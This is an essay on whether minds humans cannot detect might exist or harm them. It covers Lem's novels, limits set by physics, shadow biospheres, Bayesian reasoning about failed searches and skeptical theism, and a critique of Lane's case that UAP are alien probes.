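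Djorgovski, an astronomer at Caltech, suspects that this lack of imagination reflects deep limits of the human mind. It may, but the people in his examples had no aliens to study, and nobody imagined quantum mechanics until experiments gave physicists a reason to. Hoaxers and film studios also have an audience to please. The history is better evidence of how people search for other minds than of what they are able to imagine. Lowell and Marconi mistakenly thought they had detected intelligence because they expected Martians to dig canals and use Morse code, and people with such expectations could easily overlook a mind that did neither.

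The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem tried to imagine something less human. In *Solaris* (1961), scientists study an ocean that covers a planet and seems to be alive. When they lower instruments into it, the ocean alters them. Sometimes the signals are so violent that the instruments nearly explode, and sometimes there are none. The scientists never get the same result twice, and their research grows into a large discipline, solaristics, that reaches no undisputed conclusion. In *His Master's Voice* (1968), scientists receive a signal from space but cannot understand it or even be sure that it is a message. The narrator compares it to the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines, small-brained relatives of early humans.

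The two novels are thought experiments about different kinds of failure. The scientists in *His Master's Voice* can study the same signal as often as they like, but they have no concept of the thing it describes. In *Solaris*, the ocean reacts to the scientists but never in a regular way, so they can't base a theory on its reactions. The novels can show that such failures are conceivable, but not how likely they are.

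Simons thinks Lem's pessimism goes too far. People may lack the right questions when they first meet something new, but they can sometimes work them out. When Hans Christian Ørsted discovered that an electric current affects a magnet, scientists lacked the language to describe the results in general terms. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday made progress largely through exploratory experiments, without a theory to guide them. The example is encouraging, but a mind that noticed the experiment might not do the same thing every time, as a compass needle near a wire does. Simons quotes the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who remarked that the goddess Aphrodite, if she existed, would hardly sit still for a test of reproducible effects, and that shy birds and undercover agents behave similarly.

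### Understanding, predicting and recognising

Djorgovski observes that household pets understand little of human culture, although they evolved on the same planet as their owners. But a dog can recognise its owner, and predict a walk when the owner picks up the lead, without knowing why the owner leaves for work every morning. Understanding a mind's thoughts, predicting its behaviour and recognising that it is there are different abilities, and a creature can have one without the others. The scientists in *Solaris* believe that a mind is there but cannot predict what it will do. Conversely, if an intelligence caused some regular event in the sky, astronomers could predict the event to the minute without ever suspecting that an intelligence caused it.

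Rescher's argument is about understanding and Davidson's is mainly about recognition, so people could accept both and still hope to predict what an alien mind would do. Prediction matters most for their safety, but predictions based only on past behaviour can fail badly. Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then one day wrings its neck. The chicken could recognise the man, and it correctly predicted what he would do each day until the last. To predict that he would kill it, the chicken would have needed to know why he was feeding it, but nothing else about his thoughts.

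## Could an intelligence we cannot detect still harm us?

Rakić suggests that humans may feel the effects of beings they cannot perceive at all, unlike Russell's chicken, which could see the man who killed it. One objection is that anything that harms people has to change the matter they are made of or depend on, and instruments made of the same kinds of matter can in principle detect that change.

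Some changes that kill people are very small, but instruments can respond to much smaller ones. A whole-body X-ray dose of about 4.5 joules per kilogram kills roughly half of people who go untreated. That much energy warms the body by only about a thousandth of a degree, too little to feel. But a Geiger counter can respond to a single particle of radiation.

It follows that nothing can be both dangerous and strictly undetectable. But this does not rule out dangerous minds that people have overlooked or cannot yet detect. People might also detect an effect without realising that a mind caused it, or fail to detect anything in time.

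### Four ways round the objection

An intelligence might go undetected because it has not acted yet. A machine that had drifted into the solar system and switched itself off would have no effect on Earth while it stayed off. It would still reflect sunlight and give off a little heat, so a good enough telescope could find it, but nobody has searched everywhere. Astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide but only about half of those more than 140 metres wide, and a machine could be far smaller.

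A distant intelligence might already have acted, with effects that have not yet reached Earth. A spacecraft launched from a star 1,000 light-years away at a tenth of the speed of light would take 10,000 years to arrive, and light from its launch would reach Earth 9,000 years before it did. At 99% of the speed of light, the warning would be only about ten years. A beam of gamma rays would give no warning, because no signal can travel faster than the beam.

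An undetected intelligence might kill everyone with its first action against humanity. Instruments would record a sufficiently powerful beam of gamma rays, for example, but nobody would survive to read them. People could respond to such a danger only if there were enough time between the first detectable sign and the harm. In an extreme case, if the universe were a simulation on somebody's computer, there might be no sign at all, because that person could switch it off without first changing anything inside it.

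Finally, people might observe the effects of a mind and blame something else, as they did with infectious disease for most of history. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population between 1347 and 1351. In 1348 the medical faculty of the University of Paris blamed the plague on air corrupted by a conjunction of Saturn, Jupiter and Mars in 1345. Biologists did not identify the plague bacterium until 1894.

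Better instruments alone did not correct this kind of mistake. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria through a microscope in the 1670s, but most doctors did not accept that microbes caused disease until about two hundred years later, even though they could see both the organisms and the deaths.

People could still protect themselves from a harm before they understood its cause. During the London cholera epidemic of 1854, most doctors blamed bad air, but the physician John Snow suspected the water. In parts of south London, two companies supplied houses on the same streets. One drew water from a stretch of the Thames polluted with sewage, and the other had moved its intake upstream. Snow found 315 deaths for every 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 for every 10,000 supplied by the second. Both companies' customers breathed the same air, so it could not explain the difference.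 Snow could therefore tell that people should stop drinking the polluted water, even though he did not know what in it caused the disease.

Disease therefore shows that an unobserved cause can kill huge numbers of people while they confidently blame something else. The plague bacterium killed millions without any intelligence, which casts doubt on Rakić and Katić's claim that beings with less intelligence and worse morals than humans are an "extremely minor danger". They base this claim partly on the idea that such beings would be unlikely to detect humans. Cholera deaths, however, followed a regular pattern that Snow could find by comparing households, and a mind that wanted to stay hidden could avoid leaving such a pattern.

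### Unknown forces

The physicist Sean Carroll (2021) argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that there is very little room for an undiscovered force that a mind could use to escape detection. He thinks physicists already know all the basic laws behind everyday life, including chemistry, biology and technology. These laws make up the "Core Theory", which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's theory of gravity.

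There is good reason for this confidence, even though physicists have been wrong before. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, which means that it applies within a certain range of energies, and that the limits of this range can be worked out from the theory itself. Once experiments have confirmed such a theory within its range, discoveries outside the range should not overturn it there. Similarly, engineers could calculate how water flows through a pipe before anyone had proved that atoms exist, and the proof did not change their answers.

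In quantum field theory, particles carry the forces between other particles. If an unknown particle can push on an electron, then colliding electrons with their antiparticles can produce that unknown particle. Physicists at CERN did this for years with the LEP collider and found no new carriers of force. They could have missed a very heavy carrier, but its force would not reach even across an atom. They could also have missed a light carrier that interacts extremely weakly, and its force could have a long range. Physicists have looked for such forces by measuring the pull between small weights, and Carroll reports that any new force must be weaker than gravity at distances of more than about 100 micrometres. The gravitational pull between two adults standing a metre apart is about the weight of a small grain of sand.

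Unknown particles could also stream through people all the time, as neutrinos from the Sun do. Carroll argues they must be too rare or interact too weakly to affect how a body works.

Carroll's argument assumes that the behaviour of large things depends entirely on the behaviour of their smallest parts. Adlam (2024) questions this assumption in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, arguing that the relation between large and small scales in quantum field theory is quite symmetric. This leaves at least a technical possibility that the large does not always depend on the small. The doubt is reasonable, but it is not evidence for any particular new force. A force that acted only on whole bodies would still move them, and people could measure the movement.

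If Carroll is right, a mind could harm people only by familiar means such as heat, radiation, chemicals or moving objects. That would not make it less dangerous, since every weapon and disease works this way. But people already have instruments that detect all of these means.

### Dark matter

Carroll's claim does not cover dark matter, which astronomers have detected only through its gravity. The universe contains about five times as much dark matter as ordinary matter. Dark matter could belong to a hidden sector, a group of particles that affect one another but hardly affect ordinary matter. Such particles could conceivably make up a mind.

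Most dark matter seems unsuitable for building anything complicated. Ordinary gas forms stars and planets because its atoms collide, give off light and cool, which lets the gas contract. Dark matter has mostly stayed in diffuse clouds around galaxies, which suggests that it cannot easily lose energy. In the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters of galaxies have collided, the gas from each piled up in the middle but the dark matter passed almost straight through. Astronomers conclude from such collisions that, gram for gram, dark matter particles bounce off one another at least tens of millions of times less readily than hydrogen atoms do. Particles that interact so little with one another are unlikely to have anything like chemistry.

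However, these limits apply to dark matter as a whole. If 2% of it consisted of particles that interacted strongly with one another, most such observations would look much the same. That 2% would weigh about a tenth as much as all the ordinary matter in the universe, and it might form dark atoms and more complicated structures. Nobody has found any sign of this, but current evidence does not exclude it.

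A mind made of dark matter would have great difficulty affecting people. Astronomers' estimates of dark matter's density imply that less than a kilogram of it is inside the Earth at any moment, and a typical particle passes through in about a minute. A compact lump could contain much more, but it would probably affect people only by its gravity. A trillion kilograms of dark matter, about the mass of a small mountain, would pull on a person 100 metres away less than a thousandth as strongly as the Earth does. Geologists' portable instruments can detect a pull about a hundred thousand times weaker than that.

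### Extra dimensions

Rakić puts most weight on the possibility that unseen beings live in dimensions of space or time that humans cannot access. He imagines a bug that perceives only one dimension of space and a more advanced bug that perceives two, and suggests that humans, who perceive three, may be just as limited.

A creature can discover a dimension it cannot perceive. Suppose a bug that perceives only the surface of a table measures how the light of a small lamp fades with distance. In a two-dimensional world, the light would spread around a circle and be half as bright at twice the distance. In three dimensions, it spreads over a sphere and is a quarter as bright. If the bug measured a quarter, it could infer a third dimension.

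Physicists have similarly used gravity to limit the possible size of a hidden dimension. If space had a fourth dimension as large as the other three, doubling the distance would reduce gravity to an eighth of its strength instead of a quarter. A small, curled-up dimension would have this effect only at distances shorter than its size. Laboratory measurements agree with the usual rule down to about 50 micrometres, less than the width of a typical human hair, so any such dimension must be smaller than that. If light and ordinary matter could also enter it, it would have to be no larger than about a billionth of a billionth of a metre, or colliders would have revealed it.

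Some theories allow a much larger extra dimension if everything except gravity is confined to our three dimensions and gravity is concentrated near them. A being elsewhere in that dimension could be very close to us and still be invisible. But like a being made of dark matter, it could affect us only through gravity.

In a world with four large dimensions of space, complicated beings might not exist. Tegmark (1997), in *On the dimensionality of spacetime*, explains that no planet in such a world could keep a stable orbit, so it would either escape from its sun or spiral into it. Atoms would be unstable for a similar reason, so there would probably be no lasting objects that could make up a mind.

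Rakić also suggests that time may have three or more dimensions. Tegmark's objection is that intelligence would be of little use in such a world, because a mind could not rely on any model of its surroundings. In our world, people can measure conditions nearby and calculate what will happen next, and a small error in the measurement leads to a limited error in the result. With two or more dimensions of time, the equations of physics lose this property, and even the smallest measurement error could make the error in the prediction infinite.

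Tegmark thinks an observer in a world with more than one time dimension might still experience time as a single line, but would have difficulty staying in contact with others. If two slow-moving observers travelling in different directions of time met, they would inevitably drift apart again. Such an observer could hardly live alongside humans for long.

Tegmark says he has not proved that observers are impossible in other kinds of world. He is discussing large dimensions in a world whose laws are otherwise like ours, and Rakić could reply that the laws might be different too. But Rakić and Katić also write that unseen superintelligent beings become "even more plausible" if time has several dimensions, while Tegmark's argument is a reason to think they become less plausible.

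Rakić also says the future may already exist in a universe around us. Many philosophers believe the future exists, but they place it further along the one dimension of time people already know about. Nobody has found a way for the future to affect the present.

### The heat that thinking gives off

A mind might also be detectable by its heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information always releases heat. Erasing a bit in a computer's memory sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so the memory no longer records which it was. Under the basic laws of physics, that difference cannot vanish completely, so it must pass into the surroundings as a little extra disorder, which means heat. The minimum heat for each bit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature above absolute zero and ln 2 is about 0.693.

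1. At 300 kelvin, which is a warm room, the minimum is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.
2. A mind that erased 10³⁰ bits a second would therefore release at least 2.9 × 10⁹ joules a second, or about 3 gigawatts.

This is about as much heat as the core of a large nuclear reactor produces. The heat would be easy to find if it all came from one place. But if the mind were spread evenly through the Earth's interior, its heat would be hard to distinguish from the heat that already flows out of the Earth, which is about 15,000 times greater.

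The bound is much less useful for finding smaller minds. The human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, by one rough estimate. If each operation erased one bit, the minimum power would be about 3 millionths of a watt, whereas a real brain uses about 20 watts. The minimum also falls with temperature, so a mind in a very cold place could give off even less heat.

A sufficiently advanced mind might avoid most of this energy use, because Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer could in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by keeping its intermediate results, copying the answer and then running backwards to clear them. This takes extra memory and time, and the computer must still erase something when it corrects errors or makes room for new observations. Nobody has built a large computer that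 works this way, but because one may be possible, 3 gigawatts is not a firm minimum for a mind of that size. A mind in a hidden sector could also release its heat in a form humans could not detect. Searches for waste heat around other stars are therefore best at finding very large machines that work roughly as ours do.

### Life that biologists may have overlooked

Living things also process information and use energy, so unknown organisms on Earth should leave traces, and some scientists have proposed looking for them. According to Scientific American's *Are Aliens Among Us?*, Carol Cleland and Shelley Copley of the University of Colorado coined the term "shadow biosphere" for alternative forms of life that may survive unnoticed on Earth. These would be microbes, perhaps with a separate origin. All known life has a common origin, but Cleland (2019) argues in *A Shadow Biosphere* that there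 is surprisingly little support for the usual belief that all life on Earth does.

Biologists could easily have missed microbes whose chemistry differs from that of familiar life. *Signatures of a Shadow Biosphere* (Davies, Benner and colleagues, 2009) points out that many microbes look alike under a microscope and that biologists have grown and described less than 1% of them. Biologists identify most of the others by their genes, using chemical probes designed for familiar life, and a microbe with a different chemistry might not respond. They have overlooked a distinct form of life before: they had long known of the microbes now called archaea, but did not realise these were a separate branch of life until they could compare genes. If a microbe with a different chemistry caused a disease, people could fall ill even though tests for familiar genes would probably miss the cause.

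Davies and colleagues suggest looking for unfamiliar life where known organisms cannot survive. Known organisms probably cannot live above about 130°C. If biologists found nothing alive between 130 and 150°C but signs of life between 150 and 180°C, that would be strong evidence of a different kind of organism. In milder places, they could look for unusual molecules. Familiar life builds its proteins from "left-handed" amino acids, so a concentration of the mirror-image kind might come from unfamiliar life, although some ordinary bacteria also use mirror-image amino acids.

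Researchers had checked only a few places by 2009 and had found no sign of unfamiliar life. In the driest part of Chile's Atacama Desert, they found very little ordinary life and no sign that anything else was processing carbon. They found nothing unexpected on polar ice either. But nobody had systematically surveyed all extreme environments, and organisms that live very slowly would be hard to detect. A later article, *Schrödinger and the Possible Existence of Different Types of Life*, suggests that the lack of evidence may simply reflect the tools biologists use.

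Davies and colleagues also recommend looking for anomalies. Their example is desert varnish, a dark coating on desert rocks that contains far more manganese than the rocks beneath. It had puzzled scientists since Darwin's time, and nobody had managed to make it in a laboratory with bacteria or algae. In 2021, however, researchers led by Usha Lingappa offered a more mundane explanation, which is probably right. They reported that ordinary cyanobacteria living on the varnish store large amounts of manganese, probably as protection against sunlight.

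The most famous candidate for a different kind of life came from Mono Lake in California, which is rich in arsenic. Davies and colleagues had suggested searching the lake for microbes that use arsenic in some of phosphorus's roles, although they thought arsenic was unlikely to replace phosphorus entirely in DNA. In 2010 one of them, Felisa Wolfe-Simon, announced with another team that a bacterium from the lake, GFAJ-1, could apparently make this replacement. Other researchers tested the claim, and one of their papers, *Absence of arsenate in DNA from arsenate-grown GFAJ-1 cells* (2012), contradicted it. A later genetic study, *Signature Arsenic Detoxification Pathways in Halomonas sp. Strain GFAJ-1*, describes the bacterium as one of the most arsenic-resistant known and traces its resistance to genes that also protect the gut bacterium *E. coli*.

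In July 2025 the journal *Science* retracted the original paper over its authors' objections, as Scientific American's *‘Arsenic Life’ Microbe Study Retracted after 15 Years of Controversy* reports. The journal said that contamination had affected the results, but it did not allege misconduct. Other scientists had checked the claim fairly quickly because they could grow the bacterium and examine its DNA themselves.

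## How can evidence bear on a mind that nobody has detected?

Biologists had a sample of the Mono Lake bacterium to test, but nobody has a sample of an undetected mind, so any evidence about one must be indirect. People can still ask how probable their observations would be if such a mind existed, and how probable they would be if it did not.

### Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, relates the odds between two hypotheses before and after an observation:

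odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose one in ten patients with a cough has an infection, so the odds of infection are 1 to 9. A test is positive for 90% of people who have the infection and 5% of people who don't. A positive result is therefore 18 times as probable if the patient is infected, which multiplies the odds by 18, to 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

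If an observation is equally probable under two hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds between them stay the same. No observation can therefore favor one hypothesis over another that makes exactly the same predictions. For example, a witness who remembers only that the thief had brown eyes cannot help the police choose between two brown-eyed brothers.

The same method works for three hypotheses about aliens. Suppose somebody assigns a probability of 0.5 to there being no aliens, 0.4 to aliens that a search would probably find, and 0.1 to aliens that it could not find. These starting probabilities, called priors, are only illustrative. A search then finds nothing. Multiplying each prior by the probability of finding nothing under that hypothesis gives three products, which add up to 0.64. Dividing each product by 0.64 gives the new probabilities.

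| | Prior | Probability of silence | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Visible aliens | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Undetectable aliens | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 |

Undetectable aliens have become more probable, and are now much more probable than visible ones. But the odds in favour of no aliens over undetectable aliens are still 5 to 1, as they were before the search, because both hypotheses gained in the same proportion when visible aliens became less probable. Perrine, in *On An Epistemic Cornerstone of Skeptical Theism*, gives an example of how small such a gain can be. If two people draw cards from one pack and the first turns over the ace of spades, the chance that the second holds the eight of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 51.

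Further failed searches would change little. If a second, independent search of the same quality also found nothing, the three probabilities would be about 0.83, 0.01 and 0.17. The probability of no aliens could never rise above five-sixths, however many searches failed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* describes a similar case. The first sunrise and sunset are evidence against the theory that the Earth goes round the Sun while always keeping the same side towards it, but later sunrises are not evidence against the theory that the Earth also spins.

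The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the prior. Somebody who began with a probability of 0.4 for undetectable aliens and 0.1 for visible ones would end with 0.44 for undetectable aliens after the same silent search. Rakić's answer to the Fermi paradox has this difficulty, since both an empty galaxy and beings that humans cannot perceive would explain the silence.

### When finding nothing counts

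If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, failing to find it must make the hypothesis less probable, though sometimes by very little. So when people say, as they often do, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, they are wrong if taken literally.

The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates this with fossils. A fossil intermediate between two species is evidence that they share an ancestor. Suppose that such intermediates certainly lived if the species share an ancestor, and that the probability that they lived is 10% if not. Suppose also that, if they lived, fossil hunters have a 1% chance of finding one. A find is then ten times as probable if the species share an ancestor (0.01 against 0.001). Finding nothing is almost equally probable either way (0.99 against 0.999), because fossil hunters would probably miss the intermediates even if they had lived.

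Sober also uses an example from the physicist Arthur Eddington. A net with ten-inch holes catches only fish more than ten inches long, so the absence of small fish from the catch is not evidence that the lake has none. Similarly, a radio telescope cannot find a civilisation that does not use radio.

How much a failed search counts depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose astronomers were as likely to find a dormant machine more than 140 metres wide as an asteroid of that size, a chance of about one half. Their failure to report such a machine should then roughly halve the odds that one is there, but it should hardly change the odds for a machine one metre wide. Even halving the odds for the larger machine is too much, because astronomers might have found it and listed it as an asteroid.

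Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, argues that a lack of evidence for aliens shows their absence only if people have searched thoroughly enough, which they are far from having done. A firm conclusion does require a thorough search, but a partial search that finds nothing is still some evidence of absence. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, points out that scientists who study the distant past often appeal to missing evidence even when they had no great hope of finding any. Brewer defends the practice because it gives them a framework for investigating related assumptions, such as whether traces would have survived. It is sensible to treat missing evidence of a hypothetical mind the same way.

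### Wykstra's condition

Philosophers of religion have discussed a similar problem for decades. William Rowe argued that because nobody can see a good reason for God to allow certain suffering, such as that of a fawn burned in a forest fire, there is probably no such reason. In 1984 Stephen Wykstra replied with the Condition of Reasonable Epistemic Access, or CORNEA. It says, roughly, that failing to see something is evidence that it isn't there only if one would probably see it if it were. Philosophers call inferences that ignore this condition "noseeum" inferences, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see.

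For example, suppose a doctor drops a needle, looks at it closely and concludes that it is free of bacteria. This conclusion is unjustified, because a contaminated needle would look the same.

In Perrine's probabilistic version of the condition, an observation can take somebody from 50% confidence or less to at least 99% only if they have reason to think it would have had a probability below 0.5 if the conclusion were false. Bayes's rule is much stricter. Going from even odds to 99 to 1 takes a likelihood ratio of 99, so the observation must have had a probability of at most about 0.01 if the conclusion were false. In the example with three hypotheses, silence had a probability of 0.28 if there were aliens of either kind. That passes Perrine's test, but the silence raised the probability of no aliens only to 0.78.

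Critics point out that Perrine's test is easy to pass. Suppose the doctor also rolls a die and gets a three. The probability of seeing a clean-looking needle and rolling a three is at most one in six, even if the needle is dirty. Perrine rightly answers that the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The problem is clear from the likelihood ratio, which the roll doesn't change because a three is just as likely whether or not the needle is clean.

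Another objection, from Justin McBrayer's *Cornea and Inductive Evidence*, is that the condition would rule out a great deal of ordinary evidence. If a child has slept at nap time on each of the last 60 days at nursery, a parent can reasonably conclude that the child is asleep today. Yet the record would be the same if today were an exception, so the condition would reject it as evidence. In *Foundations of skeptical theism*, Wykstra and Perrine defend the condition by arguing that it concerns probabilities rather than what would have happened. On that reading, the record can still support the parent's conclusion, because by Laplace's rule 60 naps in a row put the odds of another at 61 to 1.

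Wykstra's condition is a good reason not to deny confidently that there are hidden minds, but it is no reason to believe in them. The doctor should assume that the needle has bacteria on it only because biologists have found bacteria on floors by other means, and nobody has done the same for hidden minds.

### Does this lead to scepticism about everything?

The standard objection to Wykstra is that his reasoning also casts doubt on other beliefs. If God may have reasons that nobody can see, God may have such a reason to deceive people, perhaps by making a young Earth look extremely old. People could not rule this out just because they see no reason for it. A sufficiently powerful hidden mind raises the same worry, since it could forge fossils, telescope images or memories.

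One reply is that people can know things without ruling out every possible deceiver, and may trust their senses and instruments until they have a particular reason for doubt. Boyce defends Wykstra along these lines in *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, arguing that a few modest principles against scepticism are enough to answer the objection.

The reply works well for somebody who thinks a deceiver is barely possible, but less well for somebody who thinks one is probably at work, because that person has a particular reason for doubt.

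### The dragon in the garage

In *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), the astronomer Carl Sagan imagines telling a visitor that a fire-breathing dragon lives in his garage. The visitor sees no dragon, and Sagan explains that it is invisible. The visitor suggests spreading flour on the floor to catch its footprints, but the dragon floats. An infrared sensor would not detect its fire, because the fire gives off no heat, and paint would not stick to the dragon, because it has no body. Sagan asks how such a dragon differs from no dragon at all.

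Each excuse narrows the claim to a less probable kind of dragon, and Bayes's rule lets us calculate the effect. Suppose the visitor starts by giving an invisible dragon a chance of one in a thousand, and that one such dragon in ten floats, one in ten of the floating dragons has heatless fire, and one in ten of those has no body. If all three tests find nothing, only the last kind is left, and its chance is about one in a million. The tests are not evidence against that kind of dragon, which was already that improbable before them.

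A claim can escape testing for legitimate reasons. Astronomers can calculate, before they search, that they would probably miss a twin of Earth 100 light-years away. They also have good reason to believe in galaxies whose light will never reach Earth, because theories that pass tests elsewhere imply that those galaxies exist. Sagan's undetectable dragon has no such support. It would also be harmless, because something that cannot affect flour or paint cannot burn anyone.

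### Where priors come from

If the prior matters so much, people need some way to choose one. One guide is simplicity, because adding an assumption never makes a claim more probable. "Aliens exist and live in a fourth dimension of space" cannot be more probable than "aliens exist". But simplicity is harder to judge when two theories make different assumptions, because there is no agreed way to count them.

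The track record of similar claims is another guide. Scientists once dismissed stones falling from the sky as folk tales, and they doubted ball lightning and sprites (electrical flashes high above thunderstorms) until recently, according to *The New Science of Unidentified Aerospace-Undersea Phenomena (UAP)* (2025). *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) mentions delayed radio echoes that were first noticed in the 1920s and are still not fully explained. This record is a good reason to expect more unknown phenomena but a poor reason to expect unknown minds, because meteorites, ball lightning and sprites all turned out to be mindless.

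The prior for an undetected mind should also depend on whether known mechanisms could account for it. Evolution has produced intelligent beings at least once, and spacecraft can leave a planetary system, so a visit from another star requires no new physics. Nobody knows of any process that would produce a mind made of dark matter, so that hypothesis deserves a much lower prior.

These guides lead to different conclusions about the general claim that some unknown minds exist and any particular claim about them. Biologists are sure that many beetles remain undiscovered, but that gives almost no support to the claim that a purple beetle with eight-inch horns lives in a particular wood. Similarly, the size of the universe may make it very likely that unknown minds exist somewhere, but it does not make it likely that one is near Earth, is hiding or is dangerous. The general claim is easier to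 believe because it rules out so little, which also makes it of little use to anyone preparing for a threat.

### Lane's case for hidden visitors

In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, for example, Lane (2025) defends the hypothesis that an extraterrestrial civilisation is active on Earth and accounts for at least one report of unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the current official term for UFOs. Lane argues that this hypothesis is rational and that academics should stop treating it as taboo, but does not say that it is established.

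Lane argues that almost any advanced civilisation would want to survive and to gather information. It could send out probes that build copies of themselves from local materials. Travelling at 1% of the speed of light, the probes could spread from the galaxy's centre to its edge in about five million years. They would hide, because a planet that knew about them might interfere, and they would destroy a civilisation only when the danger it posed outweighed the value of what they could learn from it.

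Lane's prior depends on whether there are enough civilisations, whether at least one sends out such probes, and whether the probes have arrived. Lane thinks the second and third are probable, and supports the first with an estimate of roughly 3 million possible civilisations in the galaxy. But that estimate assumes that life on suitable planets produces technology, which is much of what is in dispute. Lane's hypothesis also requires that pilots sometimes see the probes. This is less likely the better the probes are at hiding, though Lane replies that even good spies make mistakes.

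Sagan popularised the saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Lane answers that an alien visit would overturn no established science, so solid evidence would be enough. However, a claim can be consistent with all of science and still be very improbable. For example, the next person on the bus could have won last week's lottery without violating any law of physics, but this is very unlikely. A matching ticket would be convincing because it is much more probable if the person won than if they didn't. If the odds against a claim are a million to one, the evidence must be a million times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false (a likelihood ratio of a million) just to make the odds even.

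Lane's main example dates from November 2004, when a US Navy group that included the carrier *Nimitz* was training in the Pacific. Radar operators reported objects that dropped from 28,000 feet to sea level in 0.78 seconds. Four aviators then saw a smooth white object without wings, 40 to 50 feet long, moving erratically above a patch of churning water before it shot away. Another crew recorded an infrared video. Lane considers aliens the best explanation because the alternatives seem worse.

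The radar figure implies an average speed of about 11 kilometres a second, about as fast as a slow meteor. A solid object moving that fast through the lower atmosphere should cause a brilliant flash and a violent shock wave. Lane's account mentions neither, which is easier to explain if the radar was wrong. Lane cites research showing that confident witnesses are usually accurate when investigators question them early and fairly. But that research mostly concerns recognising people, and judging the distance and speed of an unfamiliar object over open water is much harder.

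Lane also argues that secret human technology becomes a less plausible explanation over time, because secrets come out. This is reasonable, but Lane's calculation is wrong. Lane starts with a probability of 0.99 for secret technology and 0.01 for aliens, and assumes that the chance of disclosure rises steadily to certainty after 30 years. A secret therefore has a one-in-three chance of lasting 20 years. Lane multiplies 0.99 by a third to get 0.33, and gives the other 0.67 to aliens. Under Bayes's rule, the 0.33 should instead be compared with the original 0.01, so the probability of aliens is 0.01 ÷ 0.34, or about 0.03.

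The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the sighting was an error. Suppose error starts at 10%, secret technology at 89% and aliens at 1%. If secret technology were completely ruled out after 30 years, error would rise to about 91% and aliens to 9%. Lane would say that 10% is too high when several witnesses and instruments agree. But people discuss the *Nimitz* case because it is among the hardest to explain of a very large number of reports. The Pentagon's UAP office received 757 reports in one period of about a year, according to an announcement on the US Air Force's 315th Airlift Wing website. Even if errors combined to produce a baffling case only once in every thousand reports, the chance of at least one among those 757 would be slightly better than even.

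### What the unexplained cases show

Lane is right that explaining most sightings does not refute the hypothesis. If 95% of the balls drawn from a bin are white and the rest are hidden from view, the hidden balls are probably white only if their colour has nothing to do with why they are hidden. Similarly, an alien craft might be especially hard to identify, so the explained sightings may not be representative of the unexplained ones. But we would expect some unexplained reports even without aliens, since some sightings are too brief or too poorly recorded for anyone to explain. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the unexplained reports barely count for or against the hypothesis.

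By August 2026, the US Department of War had released five batches of its files on UAP (Brown, 2026, *The Pentagon has now released five batches of UAP files*). Its UAP office had found no verifiable evidence of extraterrestrial beings or technology, although hundreds of cases remained unresolved. A batch from November includes a contractor's plans for an underground vault to hold "exotic material or tissue" (CBS News, 2026, *New UFO files show Pentagon contractor planned underground vault for "exotic material"*). The contractor was still looking for the material, and someone who hoped to find it might plan a vault whether or not it existed.

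Crawford doubts that UAP are alien for three reasons. Nothing logically connects them with aliens, there is no persuasive evidence that aliens cause them, and alien activity on Earth would imply a crowded galaxy, for which there is no other evidence. The last reason is weak against Lane, because one civilisation with self-copying probes could reach Earth without the galaxy being crowded. The first is stronger because, as Lane admits, nobody can say what an alien craft should look like. That makes it impossible to say how probable a given sighting would be if aliens were responsible. Lane therefore has to rely on eliminating the alternatives, and argues that few natural surprises remain in something as well studied as the atmosphere, although nobody photographed sprites, which are electrical discharges high above thunderstorms, until 1989.

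Lane suggests that the visitors might deceive people as well as hide from them. If so, they could have planted the radar signals, which would then be weak evidence of what their machines can do.

Crawford still thinks that scientists should study UAP, since they might learn something new. Szocik and Loeb (2026), in *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?*, agree with Lane that scientists should not exclude alien explanations in advance, but add that a hypothesis can be worth discussing and still too weak to guide research. For objects from other stars, they recommend further observations when these could distinguish between explanations and are worth the cost. The same test is useful for UAP. The public has seen only part of the *Nimitz* video and none of the radar data. If the Navy still has the rest, releasing it would cost little and let others check whether anything really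 fell 28,000 feet in 0.78 seconds.

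## Do undetectable minds explain why we see no aliens?

Lane thinks that aliens are already here and that pilots sometimes see them. Most people who write about the Fermi paradox instead assume that nobody has seen any sign of aliens. Rakić does too, and he sets UFO reports aside for lack of evidence.

Rakić sorts the existing explanations of the silence into three classes:

- *Exceptionality*: life or intelligence is very rare. According to the Rare Earth hypothesis, for example, complex life needs an unlikely combination of astronomical and geological conditions.
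- *Annihilation*: civilisations do not last. Asteroids or changes of climate wipe them out, or they destroy themselves or one another.
- *Communication barriers*: civilisations exist, but humans do not hear from them. They may be too far away, broadcast only briefly, use technology that humans lack, or avoid the Earth on purpose.

Rakić objects that all of these explanations are human-centred, by which he mainly means that people imagine other beings by analogy with themselves. He thinks even the theory that advanced aliens have turned themselves into something undetectable has this fault, if it supposes that they did so to hide from humans. His alternative, the "lasting human epistemological limitations solution", is that there may be beings humans have never been able to perceive because of lasting limits on what humans can know. These beings need not be hiding, superintelligent or even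 sentient. He therefore wants to replace Fermi's question with a broader one: what may exist around humans, on Earth, elsewhere or in other universes, that they cannot perceive?

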